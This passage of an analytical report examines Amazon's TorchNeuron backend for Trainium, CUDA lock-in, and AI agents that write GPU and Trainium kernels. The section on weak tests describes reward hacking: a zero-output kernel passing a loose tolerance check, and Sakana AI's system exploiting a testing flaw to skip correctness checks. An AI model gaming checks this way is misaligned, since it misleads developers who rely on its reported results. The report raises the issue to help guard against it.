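New models also tend to work on AMD's GPUs sooner than on the other two chips. SemiAnalysis says vLLM's and SGLang's release-day support for new models is concentrated on Nvidia and "passable" for AMD. It thinks TPUs may join them once TorchTPU is stable.

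AMD's customers also have the widest choice of suppliers. For its July price comparison, Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026) found several cloud companies that rent out both chips, so a team can compare them without changing cloud providers. Customers can also buy AMD's GPUs to run on their own premises.

### Which layers of lock-in does each route remove?

For programs in plain PyTorch, all three routes largely remove the dependence on Nvidia's libraries. ROCm requires the fewest changes. With TorchNeuron and TorchTPU, developers have to pay more attention to input sizes and compilation time.

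Of the three routes, only ROCm lets a team reuse much of its existing CUDA code. HIPIFY can convert many ordinary kernels and the packages that contain them, and engineers can still use most of what they know about programming GPUs. With Trainium or TPUs, a team has to replace its CUDA kernels and learn how a very different chip works. Hand-tuned kernels need substantial work on any of the three.

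ROCm reduces dependence on Nvidia's chips more than dependence on CUDA. A team that keeps its code in CUDA and translates it for AMD is still writing for an interface that Nvidia controls, and has to wait for AMD to copy CUDA's new features. If the team rewrites its kernels in Triton, it can run the same code on both companies' GPUs and no longer needs a CUDA version to translate from.

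## How did developers and analysts react to TorchNeuron?

Amazon's partners and the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis welcomed TorchNeuron, mainly because it makes Trainium easier to try. Frontier, which writes for technology executives, argued that the most expensive ties to Nvidia remain. Much of the debate still relies on Amazon's own documents because few developers have published accounts of using the software.

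### What the press reported

The first news articles repeated Amazon's main claim with slightly different wording. In *Amazon says its AI chips will work with popular coding language*, Nellis (2026) wrote for Reuters that PyTorch code would run on Trainium "without modification", then mentioned a single configuration change. In *Amazon challenges Nvidia’s software advantage with new tool*, Bishop (2026) also described a configuration change. In *Amazon targets Trainium gains with new TorchNeuron developer tool*, Woollacott (2026) used the phrase "minimal modification". Nellis and Bishop published on October 19, the day before the code was due to go public, so their articles are better evidence of what Amazon promised than of what the software can do.

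Colin Brace, who runs software at Amazon's chip unit, made a more modest case to Nellis, saying the aim was to reduce the number of steps developers need to try Trainium. He also said that switching can bring large savings, and that early customers work on robotics, voice AI and world models (which predict how an environment will change). Brace gave no figure for how many of these customers had switched to Trainium rather than just tried it. Woollacott thinks Amazon's long-term aim is to give developers an easy alternative to CUDA.

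Schultz writes that 85% of AI researchers and developers use PyTorch, and that moving to a new chip used to mean rewriting and rechecking code that teams had spent months perfecting. TorchNeuron mostly saves teams the rewriting, but they still have to check their results. The 85% includes people whose PyTorch programs depend on CUDA kernels, so it's an upper limit on TorchNeuron's audience.

### Meta and Hugging Face

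In their launch post, Bshara and colleagues quoted Jana van Greunen, Meta's director of PyTorch engineering, as saying that "developers should have a consistent experience across hardware platforms". She added that people could now experiment on Trainium with the eager mode and distributed functions they already know. Her claim is narrower than Amazon's. She did not say that programs would run unchanged or as fast as on another chip.

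Meta has reasons to want TorchNeuron to succeed. It uses several companies' chips and, GeekWire reports, has signed a multibillion-dollar deal to use Amazon's Graviton processors. PyTorch benefits too, since developers who want to use Trainium have less reason to consider another framework. But a supportive statement is a much smaller commitment than Meta made to Google's TorchTPU, which its engineers helped write. Accepting Amazon's backend into PyTorch's main repository would be a stronger sign of support.

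Hugging Face went further and changed its advice to users. Its launch post, as PyTorchKR summarises it, describes the older XLA-based software as something that forced developers to think like a compiler. Hugging Face had written Optimum Neuron to hide this from them. Hugging Face's *AWS Trainium & Inferentia documentation* shows what it involved for a small model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative. The developer first had to compile the model with a separate command, which fixed the number of texts and their length in advance. In the documentation's example, the compiled version accepted one text at a time, with a length of exactly 32 tokens. Anyone who wanted to process eight texts together, or texts of 100 tokens, had to compile another version. The program then loaded the result with a special class:

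```
from optimum.neuron import NeuronModelForSequenceClassification
model = NeuronModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained("sentiment_neuron")
```

With TorchNeuron, the developer can skip the command and load the original model with the class that GPU users load:

```
from transformers import AutoModelForSequenceClassification
name = "distilbert-base-uncased-finetuned-sst-2-english"
model = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(name).to("neuron")
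```

The compiler still has to prepare the model for each new text length, but it does so when the program first uses that length. The same script can now run on both kinds of chip. PyTorchKR reports that the same is true of several other Hugging Face libraries, including Diffusers, which generates images and video, and PEFT, which adapts a large model by training a small number of extra weights.

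For some users, TorchNeuron changes less than it seems to. According to the old documentation, people who trained models with Hugging Face's standard `Trainer` class would mostly just have to swap it for `NeuronTrainer` by changing one import line, so TorchNeuron saves them almost no typing. It helps more when a developer has written a training loop by hand or wants a feature that Hugging Face never copied into Optimum Neuron. There is also reason to be cautious about promises of one-line changes, since requiring only a few edits was not enough to make Trainium popular before.

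Hugging Face is an AWS partner, and the new arrangement spares its engineers from maintaining a second set of model classes and trainers. However, its Transformers library supports Google's TPUs in a similar way, so its support for TorchNeuron doesn't mean it prefers Trainium. Customers with the older chips that TorchNeuron doesn't support can't follow the advice to leave Optimum Neuron.

### What do developers say?

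First-hand accounts are few, and most come from companies that work with Amazon. The shortage may be partly because developers have to rent a machine from AWS to run TorchNeuron. One of the more careful guides for developers is PyTorchKR's article, which compares Hugging Face's post, PyTorch's launch post and AWS's documentation and marks where they disagree, though its author had not run the software.

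Corvoysier, a Hugging Face engineer, wrote the most enthusiastic account. Five days before the end of the team's month with a borrowed Trainium3 machine, Corvoysier tried LTX-2.5, a model that generates video and sound together. By the end of the month, half of the machine's 64 cores could produce a 10-second clip in 22 to 23 seconds, not counting the time to load the models. Five days is quick for such a model, but the team had already practiced on the machine for weeks, and a newcomer would first have to learn many of the same lessons. The time per clip doesn't show whether Trainium3 is a cheap way to make video, because that depends on what the same clip would cost on a GPU.

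The engineers at SemiAnalysis found a couple of bugs during a couple of weeks with TorchNeuron. They were most impressed by Amazon's profiler, Neuron Explorer, which Chen and Patel call "way better" than Nvidia's and AMD's. To show how finely it records the chip's activity, they made a picture of Nafea Bshara, an AWS vice-president, appear in it. Nvidia's tools are one layer of CUDA's lock-in, so this praise matters more than it might seem. But it comes from hardware specialists who enjoy reading profiles. Engineers with years of experience with Nvidia's Nsight might take months to become as quick with Neuron Explorer, even if it is the better tool.

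### The case that TorchNeuron will bring in new users

Chen and Patel also make the best independent case for TorchNeuron. They call it a major course correction and expect it to broaden the use of Trainium3 considerably. In their view, XLA had put off researchers used to CUDA. The new backend is for "everyone who isn't a frontier-lab kernel engineer". They also report that AWS hired the engineer who led Google's work on native PyTorch for TPUs and had run TPU software since the programme began. The hire suggests Amazon is serious about PyTorch, and it gives the team someone who has already dealt with many of the same problems.

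SemiAnalysis's opinion of Amazon's chips has improved over two years. Xie and colleagues recall that in 2024 the firm thought Amazon was on the way to a competitive product "eventually". In 2025 it nicknamed Trainium3 the "Amazon Basics TPU", after Amazon's range of cheap own-brand goods. By December 2026 it saw "impressive momentum". These judgements cover Amazon's hardware as well as its software, so they only partly reflect the firm's opinion of TorchNeuron.

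The firm has also published two rather different opinions of the software, both in articles with Kimbo Chen as first author. In October, Chen and Patel wrote that it was nowhere near as mature as CUDA. Five weeks later, Chen and colleagues wrote that software had once been a huge challenge for Trainium but no longer was. The opinions probably differ because the October article was mainly about training and the November one about inference. A company that serves a few well-known models needs a limited set of fast kernels, which Amazon can tune in advance. Researchers who train new models use far more of PyTorch and run into more gaps. Settling how mature the software is for them would require data on how often faults in Amazon's software cause training runs on Trainium to fail, and how long Amazon takes to fix those faults. TorchNeuron now has a public repository, so outsiders can follow at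 least the faults that users report there.

### The case that the harder lock-in remains

Frontier agrees that TorchNeuron is "a practical advance" but argues that a model written with standard PyTorch parts never depended much on CUDA. The expensive part of switching is replacing what a company has built around the model, such as custom kernels, serving software, tests, machine images and knowledge of how its own GPUs behave. For example, an operations team may know which warnings mean that a GPU is about to fail, and how to restart a training run from its last saved copy. The team would have to relearn this on Trainium, even if only one word of the model's code had to change.

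The experiences of Amazon's own showcase customers support part of this argument. Cartesia ran its voice software on Trainium with few changes to its PyTorch code, but Frontier notes that Cartesia is still writing NKI kernels for the layers that matter most to speed. Frontier says Deepgram got roughly 60% more audio per dollar than on its existing GPUs, after several months of work with AWS. Both companies found it easy to get started but then had to do chip-specific work to make the move worthwhile.

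Frontier also cites AWS's test results as evidence against the "no rewrite" claim. In August, AWS ran PyTorch's test suite on its backend and recorded about 154,000 outcomes, including 69,000 skipped tests. About 30,000 of those were tests that PyTorch would normally skip. AWS had deliberately excluded the other 39,000, and some 22,000 of these involved operators with no native Trainium version. If the normal skips are left out of the total, AWS excluded

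39,000 / (154,000 − 30,000) ≈ 31%

of the tests, and missing operators account for about 18%.

Frontier warns that these figures are not the share of programs that fail. PyTorch's suite tests one operator many times, with different number formats and inputs, and tests rare operators as much as common ones. Suppose a model uses 50 operators, and each has an 18% chance of being missing. The chance that all 50 are present would be 0.82⁵⁰, or about 1 in 20,000, so hardly any model would run without using the CPU for missing operators. Since many popular models run on Trainium, the gaps must be mostly in operators that those models don't use.

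The test results therefore matter most to people with unusual programs. Frontier lists sparse tensors, which save memory by storing only the numbers that aren't zero, among the features the beta excludes or restricts. This is an obstacle for a scientist whose simulation depends on them, but someone who runs a standard chatbot may never notice. For popular models, Corvoysier's lookup table is better evidence than Amazon's slogan or Frontier's numbers, because it records whether whole models run unmodified.

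Chen and Patel disagree with Frontier less than the headlines suggest. Chen and Patel are writing about researchers who were put off by XLA, and Frontier about companies with years of investment in Nvidia's GPUs. They would disagree over how many customers belong to each group. Amazon could settle this by updating the 2023 figures in its leaked documents, which compared customers' use of Trainium with their use of Nvidia's GPUs. The new figures would have to exclude Anthropic and OpenAI, which use so many chips that they would obscure changes among other customers. Chen and Patel's forecast would look right if use of Trainium rose over the next year or two among customers without kernel engineers, while Frontier's would look right if many customers tried Trainium but few put it into production.

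### How does Nvidia answer such challenges?

Nellis's report on TorchNeuron contains no comment from Nvidia. Nvidia generally responds to rival chips by saying that its own are more flexible and more widely available. In November 2025, when Google's TPUs were attracting attention, Nvidia wrote on X that it was delighted by Google's success, but that only Nvidia's platform ran every AI model and did so everywhere. It added that specialised chips suit particular AI frameworks or functions.

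TorchNeuron weakens the point about frameworks, because most AI developers use PyTorch. Amazon will find it harder to compete on availability, since customers can rent Trainium only from AWS for now.

Nvidia has also kept adding to its chips. Chen and colleagues list Tensor Cores, which multiply matrices; a unit that moves tiles of data between memories; and a special memory for adding up results. Developers who use Nvidia's libraries through PyTorch can benefit from this hardware without changing their programs, but teams with hand-tuned kernels often have to rewrite parts of them to get full speed from a new generation of GPUs. Frontier's argument about kernels is therefore weaker for a team that is about to move to newer Nvidia chips. Such a team has to pay for new kernel work even if it stays with Nvidia, so it should compare the cost of that work with the cost of a Trainium port.

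Nvidia is trying to reduce this burden. In December 2025 it released CUDA Tile, which lets developers describe a kernel in terms of tiles, optionally in Python, while the compiler handles the threads and special hardware. This removes some of the reasons for choosing Triton. But Triton has compilers for several makers' chips, and Nvidia built CUDA Tile for its own GPUs, so a team that adopts CUDA Tile remains just as dependent on Nvidia.

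Customers who give up CUDA for Trainium4, AWS's next chip, could still be paying Nvidia indirectly. AWS announced in December 2025 that the chip would support NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's technology for connecting other companies' chips at high speed.

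## If AI can write the kernels, does CUDA still hold developers?

Developers stay with CUDA partly because few engineers can write fast kernels for any chip, and even fewer know a chip other than Nvidia's, so rewriting custom kernels is slow and expensive. If AI models can write and tune the kernels, moving to another chip gets cheaper whichever backend a company uses. In 2026 Anthropic used AI models this way for part of its work on AMD's GPUs.

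MBI Deep Dives' *The ASIC-GPU Standoff* argues that CUDA helps people program a complicated machine, and that an AI that could write perfect machine code for any chip wouldn't need that help. But AI models still mostly write kernels in the languages that people use, and rely on the same compilers and error messages.

### Anthropic's three-day port to AMD

In November 2026, ahead of its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that its model Claude Mythos Preview had got Claude running on AMD's MI355X in about three days. Mythos wrote or converted nearly all the kernels. Tom Brown, the co-founder in charge of Anthropic's computing, said this took "basically no human intervention", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Cut AMD Chip Switch to Three Days* (2026). 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the three days with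 6 to 12 months by older methods, and that supporting a new kind of chip usually takes dozens of engineers.

Anthropic's figure of three days covers only getting prompt processing for one model to a useful speed, without all the tuning a finished system needs. In this stage the model reads the user's whole text at once, mostly through large matrix multiplications. The figure excludes the next stage, in which the model writes its answer one token at a time. The model has to read its weights again for each token, so fast kernels for this stage are designed around memory access. Training needs further kernels for the backward calculation, which the figure also excludes. A port of prompt processing can still be useful by itself, because some companies run prompt processing and answer generation on separate machines.

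The comparison with 6 to 12 months probably exaggerates the gain, since bringing up a new chip normally involves more than one stage of one model. People can also be quick if their software suits the job. Sharpe recounts in *Achieving State-of-the-Art Performance on AMD MI355* that the compiler start-up Modular, which had designed its software to work with many kinds of chip, tuned it for AMD's MI355 in two weeks, even though its engineers had no access to the chip at first. Three days with almost no human labour is still a big improvement on two weeks of a specialist team's time.

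Brown had told a similar story at AMD's conference in July. 李 reports in *一周末打通AMD全套适配* that an engineer gave Claude the task, left it running over a weekend on one rack of AMD's chips, and found a chart of steadily rising performance on Monday. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) write in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that Brown did this himself. The July story and the one told to investors are probably about the same work, because the speaker, the chip and the rough length all match, although neither account confirms it. They shouldn't count as two successes. The July reports describe a port of Anthropic's whole system for running Claude, so the narrower description given to investors is safer.

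AMD and Anthropic also announced in July that AMD will supply Anthropic with up to 2 gigawatts of MI450 series GPUs, starting in the first half of 2027, and invest up to $5 billion in the company (James, 2026, *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*). The two companies will use Claude to speed up work on ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA.

The deal involves different chips from those in the three-day port. Shan and colleagues point out that the MI455X, part of the new series, has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X and needs its own kernels. Anthropic will therefore have to repeat much of the work. Cheap kernel writing is more valuable here because a company can afford to repeat it for each generation of chips.

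In September 2025 Anthropic explained a series of faults that had made Claude's answers worse, and described how much work it takes to support several kinds of chip. Claude ran on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Each needed its own optimisations, and Anthropic had to check every infrastructure change on all three. One fault, in the XLA compiler for TPUs, sometimes caused an operation that finds the most likely next tokens to return the wrong ones, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. Writing kernels faster doesn't remove the work of checking for such faults, and supporting a fourth kind of chip adds to it.

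### How does an AI write a kernel?

An AI model rarely produces a good kernel in one attempt, so developers put it in a loop. The model writes a kernel, a compiler translates it, and a test compares its output with that of a slower program known to be correct. If the output is right, the system measures the kernel's speed. The model then revises the code using the error messages and measurements.

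Tang, Huan and colleagues (2026), in *NKI-Agent*, built such a loop at Amazon for NKI, the language for Trainium kernels. They give a matrix multiplication as an example:

1. The model calls a function named `nl.matmul`. The compiler replies that it doesn't exist and suggests `nisa.nc_matmul`.
2. The model switches functions but uses tiles of the wrong shape, and the compiler rejects them.
3. The model transposes one matrix and works through the calculation in pieces. The kernel now compiles, but its results are wrong.
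4. The model adds up the partial products in PSUM, the memory Trainium has for this purpose, and the kernel passes.

The first two mistakes come from not knowing the language, and a good error message is enough to fix them. The third is harder because the compiler accepts the code, and the problem shows up only when the code is compared with the correct program. An existing PyTorch version of a model is therefore valuable in a port, because the AI can check every kernel against it.

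AMD's *GEAK V3* describes the company's own agent for improving kernels on its GPUs. The agent plans its work, looks for a project's existing tests, draws on a database of expert knowledge and can change several files at once. A kernel in a real project often depends on code in other files, so this work is closer to what a porting engineer does than writing one isolated function.

The loop also needs chips to run on. Tang and colleagues' agent took about 20 hours to attempt 150 kernels on Trainium, or 8 minutes each. That is faster than an engineer, but one person can now run dozens of agents at once, and each needs hardware for its tests. Shan and colleagues report that AMD's developers are short of GPUs for this reason, and that AMD has less than a tenth of the capacity Nvidia reserves for internal development. A shortage of engineers could therefore become a shortage of test machines.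 Amazon may cope better, given the thousands of Trainium chips it has used to test TorchNeuron.

### When the tests are too weak

An AI-written kernel is only as reliable as its test. Tang and colleagues compare each kernel with PyTorch on random inputs and accept a number if

|kernel's result − correct result| ≤ 0.001 + 0.001 × |correct result|

This rule is reasonable when the results are around 1, but it can fail badly when they are small. Suppose a kernel must calculate softmax weights for 4,096 random scores between 0 and 1. Every correct weight is below 0.0004. A kernel that ignores its input and writes 4,096 zeros is within 0.001 of the right answer everywhere, so it passes, and it is extremely fast. Checking that the weights add up to 1 would catch this error.

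A system that rewards speed can find such gaps even if no one intends it to. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had made common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times as fast. The company soon admitted that the system had found a flaw in the testing code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

Speed can also be mismeasured, because a timer that stops before the chip has finished makes a kernel look faster than it is. Developers can guard against such mistakes by making the program wait for the chip, testing several input sizes, and keeping some tests hidden from the AI that writes the kernel. They should also run the whole model that uses the kernel and compare its final answers, as Deepgram did when it measured its word error rate after moving to Trainium.

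A kernel can also be correct but too slow to use. In *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026), a matrix-multiplication kernel that GPT-5 wrote in Triton gave correct results on every workload but ran at a fifth of the speed of PyTorch's own function, and at 60% in its best case. It was this slow even though it was tuned in a standard way, by testing several tile sizes to find the fastest.

Newer systems do much better. Tang and colleagues report that one of them, CUDA-Agent, beat torch.compile on 92% to 100% of the tasks in KernelBench, a common benchmark for GPU kernels. A different team trained CUDA-Agent on 6,000 kernel-writing tasks, rewarding it for measured speed as well as correct answers. Many KernelBench tasks also chain several operators, so a model can gain speed by fusing them. A single large matrix multiplication leaves less room for improvement, because Nvidia's engineers have spent years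 tuning that operation.

### How well does AI write kernels for Trainium?

Tang and colleagues tested models on 150 tasks in three groups: single operators, several operators fused into one kernel, and whole components such as a transformer layer. They compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with Qwen3-Coder, a small open model they had trained on 647 examples of NKI work. The table shows how many kernels compiled and gave correct results.

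| Model | Single operators | Fused operators | Whole components | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, one attempt | 10% | 8% | 0% | 6% |
| Opus 4.8, up to ten rounds with tools | 84% | 74% | 74% | 77% |
| Trained Qwen3-Coder, one attempt | 50% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Trained Qwen3-Coder, up to ten rounds with tools | 30% | 16% | 16% | 21% |

On single operators, the small model beat Opus by a wide margin when each had one attempt. Opus had presumably seen little NKI code, since far less of it exists than CUDA code. CUDA's long history gives AI programmers, like human ones, more examples to learn from. But Opus made up for this once it could compile and test its code. This suggests that a chip maker with a new language doesn't need two decades of public code if it offers a reliable compiler, clear errors and chips to test on.

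The small model did worse on single operators when it had the tools. It sometimes tried to fix correct code after an unrelated warning, or used up its ten rounds exploring alternatives. A company that wants to save money with a small model may do best to stop the loop as soon as a kernel passes.

People still supplied some of the knowledge. Tang and colleagues found that adding templates for two-, three- and four-dimensional inputs to the model's instructions improved results on the hard tasks more than any other change. In *Exploiting Native Hardware Heterogeneity* (2026), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles tuned a Trainium kernel with AutoHelix, an agent loop from Amazon's AWS Labs that they had modified to add constraints from human experts.

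At Opus's success rate, a team that needs ten new kernels would get seven or eight and have to find another way to write the rest. It would also have to make them fast, because Tang and colleagues tested the kernels only for correctness. They ran their tests on first-generation Trainium, which TorchNeuron doesn't support, with an older version of Amazon's software. Stronger models have come out since, so a team that tried this now might well get more than eight.

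### Do the same tools also help Nvidia?

Several observers, including JPMorgan investment strategist Michael Cembalest, think AI will erode CUDA's advantage. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*, draws a similar conclusion from Anthropic's port to AMD GPUs. Liang (2026), in *How AMD and Anthropic plan to build an AI factory*, calls AMD's partnership with Anthropic a new variable for Nvidia, whose power has depended on CUDA as well as fast chips.

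Shan and colleagues add that AMD in particular may gain because it has published the source code of its compiler and most of its kernels, so an agent can study working examples and trace an error into the compiler. With cuBLAS, Nvidia's closed matrix library, the agent can only observe what the finished kernels do. SemiAnalysis, where Shan and colleagues work, once gave AMD no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia but now gives it a great chance, provided AMD can produce its new systems in volume and give its engineers enough GPUs.

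AI could also shorten the delay before new methods reach chips other than Nvidia's. Hugging Face's *Creating custom kernels for the AMD MI300* explains that a new method often comes with a kernel tuned only for Nvidia's latest hardware. If an agent can convert the kernel overnight, AMD's or Amazon's customers no longer have to wait for a specialist to do it.

However, Anthropic is not a typical developer. It makes one of the best models for this work and employs engineers who can judge the result. It already ran Claude on three other kinds of chip, so it had working versions to test against. Meta is in a similar position. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) explains that Meta uses Nvidia's GPUs, AMD's GPUs and its own chips, partly to limit lock-in. Their paper on training with AMD's GPUs lists 58 authors. Even if many had small roles, few companies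 could put together such a group. A small company can rent a capable model, but it may not have good tests or anyone who would notice when a kernel is subtly wrong.

The same tools also make CUDA code faster, as CUDA-Agent's results show. Suppose a company gets 11% more work per dollar on Trainium than on its Nvidia GPUs. AI then makes its Trainium code 5% faster and its CUDA code 15% faster. Trainium's advantage shrinks to

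1.11 × 1.05 / 1.15 ≈ 1.013

or about 1.3%, which may not be worth a port even if AI has made the port cheap. The gain could just as easily go the other way, since younger software usually has more room for improvement. A company should therefore tune both versions with AI before it compares them.

According to Arpu's *The Wrong Nvidia Moat*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thinks CUDA's value lies in its installed base, not its code. Someone who writes a CUDA kernel can run it on GPUs in nearly every cloud and in many offices and laboratories. An AI can translate that kernel for Trainium, but it can't put Trainium chips in a hospital's own data centre. The number of machines that can run the code matters most to people who publish software for others to use, and much less to a company that runs one model in one cloud.

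Kernels also determine only part of a system's speed. In spring 2026, software improvements multiplied the output of AMD's MI355X on the model Kimi K2.5 by 7.7 in 25 days. Yet SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* found that Nvidia's GB200 system, which links 72 GPUs in one rack, was still about five times as fast. Most of the AMD setups used only four or eight GPUs and didn't divide the work among many machines. Better kernels can't make up for slow connections between chips, though AI may also help write the software that divides the work.

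Compiler start-ups offer another way to save kernel engineers' time. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026) contrasts AI agents with compilers that search for a fast way to run a calculation. Luminal, for example, is building an open-source compiler that generates many equivalent versions of a program and looks for the fastest. It generates them using rules that preserve the meaning of the calculation, so it is less likely than an AI model to produce a kernel that is fast but wrong. But it can only find versions its rules allow, while an AI model may try a different method.

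### What does this mean for TorchNeuron?

AI-written kernels complement TorchNeuron for most teams. A kernel is useful only if the rest of the model can call it, and TorchNeuron lets developers register an NKI kernel as an ordinary PyTorch operator. A team can first run its whole model through TorchNeuron, then use the profiler to find the slow parts and have an agent write kernels for those. The team can test each kernel by comparing its output with that of the original PyTorch code. If TorchNeuron lacks an operator and keeps running that operation on the CPU, an agent may be able to write the operator in hours, so the team wouldn't have to wait for Amazon to add it.

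AI would help most with the tuning that took Deepgram and AWS months. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on computing and would gain 11% from Trainium. A $300,000 port would take three years to pay for itself. If $200,000 of that is for kernels and tuning, and AI cuts that part to $20,000, the port costs $120,000 and pays for itself in about 15 months. Even if the kernels and tuning were free, it would take a year, because the company would still have to spend $100,000 on testing and on changing how it runs the model.

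TorchNeuron matters less to a company like Anthropic, which already programs Trainium directly and can use AI to write more of its own code. In time, smaller companies might also ask an agent to turn a PyTorch model directly into NKI kernels. But they would have to maintain that code and retest it whenever the model or Amazon's compiler changed. With TorchNeuron, Amazon does much of this maintenance.

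AI also makes it easier to fill gaps in Google's and AMD's software, so Amazon can't count on a better PyTorch backend to keep it ahead of them. But Amazon has a new reason to open-source its graph compiler, neuronx-cc. With the source code, an agent that runs into a compiler fault could look for the cause and propose a fix, instead of rearranging the program to avoid the fault.
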